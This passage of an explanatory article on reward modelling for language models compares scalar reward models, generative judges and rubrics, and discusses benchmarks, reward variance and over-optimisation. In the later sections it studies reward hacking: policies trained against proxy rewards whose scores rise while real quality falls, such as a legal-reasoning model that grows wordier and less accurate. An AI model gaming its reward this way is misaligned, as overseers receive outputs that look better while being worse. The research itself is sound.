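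Anyone can read a specification and object to it, but people may take years to notice a preference hidden in pooled comparisons. Raters are usually people who happened to take the job, and a majority of them has no obvious right to settle moral questions for millions of users. A written rule could require the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant even if most raters found this annoying. It would also treat all users alike and make it harder for raters to steer the model by misreporting their preferences.

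The case for a common standard is strongest on safety. Wang, He and colleagues report that raters in MultiPref agreed completely about harmlessness in 87 percent of pairs but took opposite sides on overall preference in 46 percent. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share a common standard on safety, and add that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

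Critics reply that someone still has to write the standard. Ali and colleagues argue that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, bypasses human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance and risks imposing the narrow values of a small group of developers. Conitzer and colleagues ask how a developer could combine diverse preferences into a constitution that represents people fairly. If people vote on the principles, a majority can still override a minority, and the votes still don't record how strongly people feel, though people can at least see what they are voting on.

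Raters also have to interpret a specification. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters who read the same instructions differently are in effect judging by different objectives, and this difference again becomes hidden context. More precise wording would sometimes help, but no document can settle how every answer should balance brevity against detail, and there is little reason to make all users accept the same balance.

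A common standard and personal choice can work together if they cover different things. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as one form of "steerable" pluralism, in which a model adapts to the values of a particular user or group. For example, a developer could fix the rules on dangerous requests for everyone and let users choose length, tone and technical level, which cause much of the disagreement among raters. The hard cases are preferences that affect the user's own welfare or other people, such as wanting reassurance about a symptom that needs a doctor.

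## Choosing the form: a score, a written judgement or a rubric

Most of the reward models so far turn a prompt and an answer directly into one number. A developer can instead use a generative judge, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Or the developer can have a model mark the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. All three must end in a number, because reinforcement learning needs one, but they differ in what they cost, what a developer can check and how they fail.

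To compare them, take a user with $20,000 in savings who asks whether to put all of it towards the mortgage.

- Answer A recommends keeping six months' expenses in reserve and comparing the mortgage rate with what savings earn after tax. It is long, and it doesn't mention that the lender may charge for early repayment.
- Answer B is short, works out how much interest the user would save and warns about the charge. It then tells the user to pay in the whole $20,000.

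### One number

A language model predicts the next token in two stages. It turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, the developer swaps the final layer for one with a single output and reads that output at the end of the answer:

$$r = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

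Here $h_1,\dots,h_n$ is the list at the last token. Training on comparisons sets the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and usually adjusts the rest of the network too.

Suppose each list has three entries, though real ones have thousands. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, and the lists are (2, 1, 0) for answer A and (1, 2, 1) for answer B. A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap of 0.8 gives a 69 percent chance that a rater prefers A.

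A score takes the least compute of the three forms because the model processes each answer once and writes no text. But the developer sees only the two scores, 1.4 and 0.6. The entries in the list have no labels, so the developer can't tell whether A won because of its advice about a reserve or because it is longer.

### A written judgement

A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary final layer. The developer gives it instructions, the user's question and one or both answers. It might write that B is clearer and mentions the repayment charge, but that running out of cash is the bigger risk, then choose A.

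A developer can get a reward from this text in several ways. A judge that sees one answer at a time can rate it from 1 to 5, and the developer can average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives answer A a 10 percent chance of a 3, a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 30 percent chance of a 5, the reward is 4.2.

A judge that compares two answers only names a winner. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned these verdicts into a numerical reward. The policy wrote one reference answer to each question, and the judge compared every other answer with it twice, once in each order. Each win earned an answer half a point, so its reward was 0, 0.5 or 1. Swapping the order limits the effect of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer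 because it comes first or second.

Some judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Others are trained further on labelled pairs, earning a reward when their verdict matches the label. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two judges this way on 5,000 comparisons. The average score on four tests of reward models rose from 45.3 to 55.0 for Tulu3-8B but fell from 75.0 to 74.7 for Qwen3-8B, which was already a much better judge.

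A judge that reasons in writing is not always more accurate than a model that gives only a score. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both kinds of model on RM-Bench, the test in which the worse answer sometimes has the better style. J1-Llama-70B, a judge trained to reason, scored 82.7, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.8. The carefully curated comparisons used to train the Skywork model probably mattered more than its form.

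### AI raters in place of people

A generative judge can also label pairs in place of a human rater, rather than scoring the policy's outputs directly. The developer then trains an ordinary scalar model on those labels. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the dataset from which Kawabata and Sugawara took their 5,000 comparisons.

AI labels are cheap and fast, but a single judge tends to repeat the same errors across the whole dataset. AI judges are known to be biased by the position and length of responses and to prefer their own outputs. In the Skywork experiments, curation that involved people helped far more than filtering by language models alone.

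An AI rater with a search engine may well be more accurate than a hurried person on questions of fact. But its verdict on a question of taste is a prediction of what people would prefer, which a developer can check only by asking them.

### A rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper first released in 2025, used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each question has its own rubric, and a language model writes it from the question and a reference answer. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* ask for a weight for each criterion and sort the criteria into four categories:

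- "Essential" criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, and an answer that misses one is invalid.
- "Important" criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- "Optional" criteria cover style and extra depth.
- "Pitfall" criteria cover common mistakes and omissions.

A rubric for the mortgage question might look like this, with invented weights.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
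| Advises keeping an emergency reserve | Essential | 5 | Yes | No |
| Compares the mortgage rate with the return on savings | Important | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions a possible early-repayment charge | Important | 3 | No | Yes |
| Works out the interest saved | Optional | 1 | No | Yes |
| Uses fewer than 150 words | Optional | 1 | No | Yes |

A judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and a program combines the marks using the weights $w_j$:

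$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Answer A gets 8 of the 13 available points, or 0.62, and B gets 5, or 0.38. The result depends heavily on the weights. If every criterion counted equally, B would win 0.60 to 0.40. If the reserve had a weight of 2 instead of 5, the answers would tie.

The weighted average also gives B a score of 0.38, even though B misses an essential criterion and should be invalid. To prevent this, the developer needs a separate rule that gives any such answer a score of zero.

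The judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall rating instead of marking each criterion separately. This takes less work, but the developer can't see how the judge weighed the criteria.

The judge can also apply a rubric to two answers at once. In the Open Rubric System, it first lists the main differences between them, then writes criteria and weights for that pair. For each criterion $k$ it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program calculates

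$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_kv_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the verdicts for A against B on the criteria above are 2, 2, −2, −2 and −1. Multiplying each verdict by its weight and adding the results gives 10 + 6 − 6 − 2 − 1 = 7. Dividing by the total weight of 13 gives 0.54 in A's favour.

On RewardBench 2, a judge scored 90.7 when it wrote the criteria after seeing both answers, compared with 86.2 when it wrote them from the question alone. However, a judge that has seen both answers may already favour one and choose criteria that support it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

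Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with judges that simply rated each answer on a scale. The best rubric method improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The gains are relative, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.39 would count as 30 percent. The larger gain came on HealthBench, which also marks answers with rubrics, so training and testing rewarded the same kind of completeness.

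Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* points out that a rubric can penalise a policy for faulty steps that happened to lead to the right answer, which a reward based only on whether the answer is right cannot do.

### Cost, inspection and typical errors

| Form | Work for each judgement | What the developer can inspect | Typical errors |
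|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | One pass through the network | The score | Hidden shortcuts, such as rewarding length |
| Generative judge | Writing an assessment | The stated reasons and verdict | Position bias, and reasons that did not drive the verdict |
| Rubric | Writing or retrieving the criteria, then marking them | The criteria, weights and marks | Missing criteria, overlapping criteria and badly chosen weights |

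Written reasons are easier to read than a bare score, but they come from the same model. A judge that prefers answer A for its length can still justify its choice with a sensible paragraph about emergency funds. Marks on a rubric are more informative because anyone can check that answer A never mentions the repayment charge. Overlapping criteria are harder to spot. If the mortgage rubric also included "considers financial risk", answer A would get credit for the reserve twice.

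How long a judge takes depends mainly on how much text it writes. Xu and colleagues timed several judges on 100 prompts. Their system, Rubric-ARM, took 33.5 seconds, including the time to write the rubrics. One version of RM-R1-7B, a judge that reasons at length, took 260 seconds. At these speeds, scoring the million summaries from the Reddit experiment would take about four days with Rubric-ARM and a month with RM-R1.

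In the largest experiment by Jia and colleagues, the judge ran on 128 graphics processors. Scoring the answers took 45 percent of each training step, and writing them took 33 percent. They reported that training was still only slightly slower than with a scalar model, because scoring and writing could overlap.

### One score or several

A scalar model can have more than one output. A developer might train one output on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness, then combine the two scores. With only one score, the raters have to make the trade-off themselves whenever they choose between a useful answer and a safe one.

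Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and a second scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the second answer wins by 6.0 to 5.5. If helpfulness counts for 70 percent, the first wins by 6.5 to 5.6. A minimum harmlessness score of 5 would rule out the first answer whatever the weights. The developer can change the weights or the minimum without collecting new labels.

The weights mean little unless the scores use comparable units. Bradley–Terry training does not ensure that one point of helpfulness is worth the same as one point of harmlessness, so a developer should check the spread of each score before choosing weights.

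Scoring each quality separately does not necessarily make a reward model more accurate. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 experiments, predicting five qualities gave no advantage over predicting helpfulness alone. The main benefit of separate scores is that the developer can see and adjust the trade-off between qualities.

### Learning the weights from people

A developer can set the weights by hand, let the judge choose them or estimate them from people's choices. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, estimated weights for plans to repair damage that an AI agent had caused on a computer, such as a confidential file posted in a public channel.

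The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and explain their choices. They used 40 such responses to draw up eight criteria, including speed, focus on the core problem, avoiding side harms and respect for the user's choices. Raters then scored plans on all eight and picked the better plan in 1,130 pairs.

Logistic regression on these choices gives each criterion a weight, which is how much one extra point on that criterion changes the log-odds that people choose a plan. When the inputs are the differences between two plans' scores, this is a Bradley–Terry model, so the weighted rubric is a small reward model. Its reward is the weighted sum of a plan's scores on the named criteria.

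The weights varied by scenario. Autonomy and communication mattered more in mental health support, and speed mattered more in urban routing. In scenarios about energy use in cloud computing, each additional point for focus added 0.40 more to the log-odds than it otherwise would.

As an invented example, suppose focus normally has a weight of 0.5 and comprehensiveness a weight of 0.2. One plan scores 2 points higher on comprehensiveness, and the other scores 1 point higher on focus. The log-odds of people choosing the more comprehensive plan are (0.2 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = −0.1, so they choose it 48 percent of the time. If the weight of focus rises to 0.9 in another setting, they choose it 38 percent of the time. One fixed set of weights would be wrong in at least one of the two settings.

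The estimated weights are averages over raters who often disagreed. When two raters judged the same pair, their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.15. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in priorities, though some of it may be noise from a difficult task.

### When the rubric misleads the judge

Kawabata and Sugawara tested the effect of poor rubrics. They used the hardest part of RM-Bench, had each model write five rubrics for each pair of answers, and asked GPT-5 to grade the rubrics. They compared the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

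| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A random rubric made little difference to accuracy, but a poor one lowered it by 11 to 12 percentage points. In the mortgage example, a rubric with criteria for being encouraging and giving a clear yes or no would make the judge more likely to choose B.

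The experiment's design partly explains the benefit of good rubrics. GPT-5 graded rubrics on whether they captured the user's intent and whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a rubric that pointed to the preferred answer was more likely to count as good. The results show that judges follow both good and bad rubrics, but a developer who doesn't already know the preferred answer can't use this grading method to identify the good ones.

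Kawabata and Sugawara's system, C2, tries to learn the difference. For each labelled pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each rubric $r$ changes the judge's margin in favour of the preferred answer:

$$m(r) = \log P(\text{preferred} \mid r) - \log P(\text{rejected} \mid r)$$

A rubric is helpful if it leads the judge to the preferred answer and gives a larger margin than using no rubric, and misleading if it leads the judge to the rejected answer and gives a smaller margin. One model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The judge learns to recognise misleading rubrics, and when it spots one, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

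With Qwen3-8B, learning from comparisons raised the average on four tests from 74.7 to 78.5, about the same as using rubrics from a model four times the size (78.4). With Tulu3-8B, it raised the average from 55.0 to 58.3, far below the 70.4 reached with the larger model's rubrics, so it did not fully make up for a weak rubric writer.

### When judges disagree about the same rubric

Two judges can apply the same rubric differently. In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with the same medical rubrics but five different judges. The policy scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. The difference between the highest and lowest scores after training (0.043) was slightly larger than the gain from training with the worst judge (0.039).

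Averaging two judges' ratings did not solve the problem. A policy trained with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone scored 0.296, one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 0.338, and one trained on their average rating scored 0.307. *Judging the Judges* therefore made two changes.

One method gives more weight to confident judges. Each judge assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 5, and its confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + the variance of that distribution). Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4, so its confidence is 1. Another is split evenly between 2 and 4, which gives an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 1.5, or 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

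The other change is a filter that ignores an answer if the judges disagree too much. In the medical experiments, the limit was 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The policy writes eight answers to each question and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average, so giving a disputed answer the average reward removes its influence. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the two changes together raised the HealthBench score to 0.364. Confidence weighting without the filter gave 0.330, which was worse than either judge alone.

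The size of this gain is uncertain. In a test of different limits with the other pair of judges, ignoring no answers gave a score of 0.314, ignoring about 2 percent gave 0.273, and ignoring about 5 percent gave 0.330. There is no obvious reason for the middle option to be the worst, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The researchers also used some of the test prompts to choose the medical limit. On GPQA Diamond, where they trained each policy five times, the method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

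The filter may also discard useful warnings. Liu, Harrington and colleagues note that the judges may disagree because only one of them has noticed a safety problem. On a subjective task, ignoring disputed answers would steer training towards whatever the judges already agree on, much like discarding the pairs on which human raters disagreed.

### Do rubrics remove the need for human rankings?

Jia and colleagues gave one section of their paper the heading "Say Goodbye to Scalar Reward Model". Their judge is an ordinary language model with no special training, and it follows standards written in a text that anyone can edit. This does not by itself show that developers can stop asking people which answer is better.

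*Rubrics as Rewards* comes closest to supporting this, because it builds its rubrics from a question and a reference answer, without comparisons. But someone still has to decide that the reference answer is good, which is manageable for a medical question on which experts agree but requires preferring one poem to all the others when the task is to write a poem about a goldfish.

Other systems use preference labels more directly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which applies rubrics to generated images, has a model explain why people preferred one image to another. It keeps an explanation only if a judge that uses it picks the image people preferred, then merges the remaining explanations into one rubric.

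| System | How it uses preference labels |
|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM, by Xu and colleagues | Rewards both the rubric writer and the judge when the verdict matches the label |
| C2, by Kawabata and Sugawara | Separates helpful rubrics from misleading ones, and trains the judge |
| Open Rubric System, by Jia and colleagues | Chooses the general guidelines for writing rubrics |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Supplies the examples from which a model writes the rubric, and checks the result |

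These labels make a large difference. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 on Xu and colleagues' tests when it simply wrote and applied rubrics. Rubric-ARM, two copies of the same model trained on preference data, averaged 74.8. An earlier rubric system that learned only by imitation averaged 70.1.

The Open Rubric System tested changes to its guidelines on about 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. In each round, a model proposed 32 edited versions, a judge applied each version to all the pairs, and the four versions whose results most often matched the human labels went through to the next round. This process raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4, with the experts' original guidelines, to 90.7.

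Two thousand pairs is far fewer than the millions used to train some scalar models, so rubrics can greatly reduce the number of rankings a developer needs for training. The labels don't have to come from people either, as UltraFeedback shows. But developers still need people's choices to test whether the system works on questions of taste. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* needs only a few labelled pairs to write a rubric, yet it measured its improvement of 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points by agreement with human labels. One of its four tests contains 14,400 human comparisons.

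A comparison between two systems built on Qwen3-8B suggests that rubrics help more with complex reasoning than with predicting people's preferences. The Open Rubric System averaged 82.6 on four tests, and a scalar Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs averaged 77.6. The rubric system was far ahead on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests complex reasoning, but the scalar model led by 76.4 to 73.5 on PPE Preference, which tests preference prediction. With a judge about 30 times as large, the rubric system won all four tests, so a stronger judge can overcome this weakness, but it needs much more compute.

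Comparisons can also reveal trade-offs that a rubric leaves out. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 their eight criteria and asked it to choose repair plans. They also trained a reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters on the 1,130 human comparisons. People preferred the results of the small model's choices, which rated 45 points higher on a chess-style scale, equivalent to winning about 56 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned how the importance of each criterion changes with the situation. They reported significance tests comparing each method with an agent that used neither, but no test of the 45-point difference between the two methods, so that difference is suggestive at best.

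### Correcting explicit criteria

The best defence of rubrics is that people can inspect and correct them. Suppose a financial adviser points out that the mortgage rubric omits credit card debt, which usually carries a higher interest rate than a mortgage. The developer can add one line, and it applies to the next answer. To correct a scalar model, the developer would have to discover the gap from its scores, collect comparisons in which such debts matter, and retrain the model without knowing exactly what else would change.

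Jia and colleagues tried a version of this. They compared their system's verdicts with human labels in particular areas, looked for repeated mistakes and proposed changes to the guidelines, which human experts reviewed. This raised accuracy modestly, from 80.9 to 82.3 percent, on the Chinese part of PPE Preference, which covers more than 40 kinds of request. The researchers needed the human rankings to find where the rubric was wrong, and the experts could correct it because it was written down.

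Rubrics also become harder to inspect as their number grows. A person can read one set of guidelines, but the Open Rubric System generates new criteria and weights for every pair of answers, too many for anyone to read during a training run. A developer could check a random sample, plus the pairs that the rubric ranks differently from human raters.

Some standards are also hard to write down. For example, the experts who scored business proposals wrote criteria that mostly did not help a model predict their scores. A rubric suits requirements that people can state in advance, such as mentioning a repayment charge. Comparisons give more direct evidence about tone, originality or elegance.

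### What developers use

Most developers collect pairwise rankings, which they can use for any of the three forms: to train a scalar model, to train a generative judge or to refine a rubric.

NVIDIA and Skywork AI have published scalar reward models along with the data or methods behind them. The clearest account of a developer using rubrics comes from Jia and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen applications. They trained an in-house 235-billion-parameter language model twice, once with a scalar reward model and once with the Open Rubric System, and kept the other settings the same. The average score on five public tests was 68.4 with the scalar model and 71.3 with rubrics. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench fell by one point.

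They also found that comparing answers in pairs helped. Scoring each answer separately under the same principles averaged 69.4, only one point better than the scalar model. They used a single policy in the experiment and do not say whether Alibaba trains its released Qwen models this way.

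## Testing a reward model, and what training against it does

Developers can test scalar models, generative judges and rubrics the same way. They set aside some human comparisons before training, then count how often the output the rater chose gets the higher score. Only this kind of test checks a reward model directly against people's judgements.

Developers often compare the result with how often two raters agree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, compares its larger reward model's 66.5 percent on news summaries with an agreement rate of 66.9 percent between raters. A model could score higher than the rate at which raters agree.

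Suppose each rater matches the majority view on 80 percent of pairs, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both match it (64 percent of pairs) or both depart from it (4 percent), so they agree 68 percent of the time. A model that always predicts the majority view matches a single rater 80 percent of the time. If the developer instead uses the majority choice of three raters as the label, the same model matches that label on about 90 percent of pairs.

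For the news summaries, the real limit could be from 67 to 79 percent. It is 79 percent if every pair is equally hard, and 67 percent if raters are unanimous on a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, because no model can do better than chance on evenly split pairs. A reward model that scores 66.5 percent may therefore be nearly perfect or 12 points below the limit, and the developer needs several labels per pair to find out which.

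The human labels used to test a reward model must play no part in tuning it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers adjusted an LLM judge until it matched 80 percent of the human labels on a small set of examples. On the full set, which covered 54 code repositories, it matched only 51.9 percent.

A held-out test set usually comes from the same sources as the training data, but the policy's outputs change as it trains. In the summarisation study, the reward models matched raters on 62 percent of comparisons between summaries from policies trained on human feedback. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, matched raters on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from the imitation models, but on only about 50 percent for the feedback-trained policies, which is no better than guessing.

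### What RewardBench 2 measures

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models without collecting their own labels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them previously unreleased questions from chatbot users. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must give the good one the highest score.

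| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot invented facts and basic errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Notice a broken rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution | Majority voting, then a manual check |
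| Safety | 450 | Prefer the right choice between answering and refusing | Rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer an answer to the question asked | Bad answers responded to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike | A manual check |

On most RewardBench 2 items, a model must rank one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of the 50 percent typical of tests with two answers. If a model ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 80 percent of the time, and the three results are independent, it passes 51 percent of these items. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on following precise instructions.

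The ties domain tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 0.9. The order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers (0.8) is larger than the gap between "green" and the wrong answer (0.3). A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by always choosing "red" over "green" than by choosing "green" over "brown", so the reward model loses marks.

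Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers because preference labels are subjective. A high score on these questions is therefore good evidence that a reward model can detect errors, but weak evidence that it can predict which poem about a goldfish people would like.

### Whether the benchmark predicts results

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it chose. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to how well a reward model will do in best-of-N sampling, at least on tasks like these, most of which have correct answers.

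The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about 60, so a higher benchmark score within that range made little difference.

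Some high-scoring reward models barely helped, mostly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Results also suffered when the two had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the method used to train a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

The original RewardBench had a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those that scored higher on it tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

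### Why accuracy is not enough

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm makes outputs that score above the policy's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the policy's usual outputs get almost the same score, the algorithm gets little signal for changing the policy, even if the scores are in the right order.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this separation with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean across the policy's own outputs:

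$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's outputs to prompt $x$. The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is provably at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts.

Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the better answer first, so both are 100 percent accurate. But the variance of the scores is 0.25 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second, so the minimum training time in the theorem is about 14 times as long for the second.

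Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on that scale, a model can give nearly identical scores to the policy's usual answers if its scores differ mainly among answers the policy almost never produces. Because policies differ in their usual answers, a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

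The experiment to test this used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. Other reward models were trained to predict its preferences, using pairs from the policy, an existing dataset or a mixture of the two. Another model was made perfectly accurate but low in variance by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
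|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A policy trained with the perfect-order model improved significantly more slowly than policies trained with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the imperfect models worked better than training with the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

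These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the researchers note that the negative correlation depends partly on including the artificial perfect-order model. The theorem also concerns how fast the policy improves, not how good it eventually becomes. With longer training, imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and some began to do harm. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most but did not produce the best policy, because the model was inaccurate.

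Variance matters less for best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. This may help explain why RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-N results much better than reinforcement learning results.

A developer can check for both problems before training by sampling several answers from the policy for each training prompt, looking at the spread of the reward model's scores, and having people rank some of the same answers. This takes few resources compared with a training run, and it tests the reward model on outputs it will have to score.

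### Over-optimisation

A reward model can pass all these checks and still fail later, because training changes the policy's outputs. Over-optimisation means training against a reward model so far that the outputs' scores rise while their real quality falls.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) tested the effect of optimising policies more strongly against a reward model. Raters judged summaries from policies trained against an early version of the reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

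The team also tried choosing summaries by their ROUGE scores. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. The learned reward was therefore a better proxy than a formula written in advance, but it was still a proxy, as Clark and Amodei had warned in 2016.

Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies and measured the result with the gold model.

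They described how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

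If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which means a KL divergence of 4. The divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking from more would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more, though the researchers tested only two sizes.

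Random error in the proxy explains only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore gives half the gain the scores suggest, but it never makes the answers worse on average.

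Quality falls only if the proxy makes a different kind of error on unusual outputs. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to outputs unlike the training data, where a rule such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

The gold model let Gao and colleagues measure precisely how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. If the gold model itself scored confident answers too highly, extra confidence would have counted as an improvement.

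### Newer measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. Correcting for length didn't solve it either, and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the number of comparisons limits the gain. Their simplified theory gives each possible answer an independent, normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The gain over the starting policy can then be no more than

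$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and a developer can do no better than choose the best of them.

If $p$ is 1 and the KL divergence is not the limiting factor, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4, only 38 percent more. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy move further no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Moving further than that risks over-optimisation.

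The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, while $M$ itself explained 57.1 percent. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment is strong evidence that returns diminish but weaker evidence for the exact curve. The experiment used no human preferences, and it selected or reweighted a fixed policy's answers instead of training a policy. The theory also treats a comparison of two answers as giving no information about the quality of a third, whereas a real reward model generalises across answers.

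*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports a failure in which quality was measured more concretely, by accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45 of a training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

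### Training against judges and rubrics
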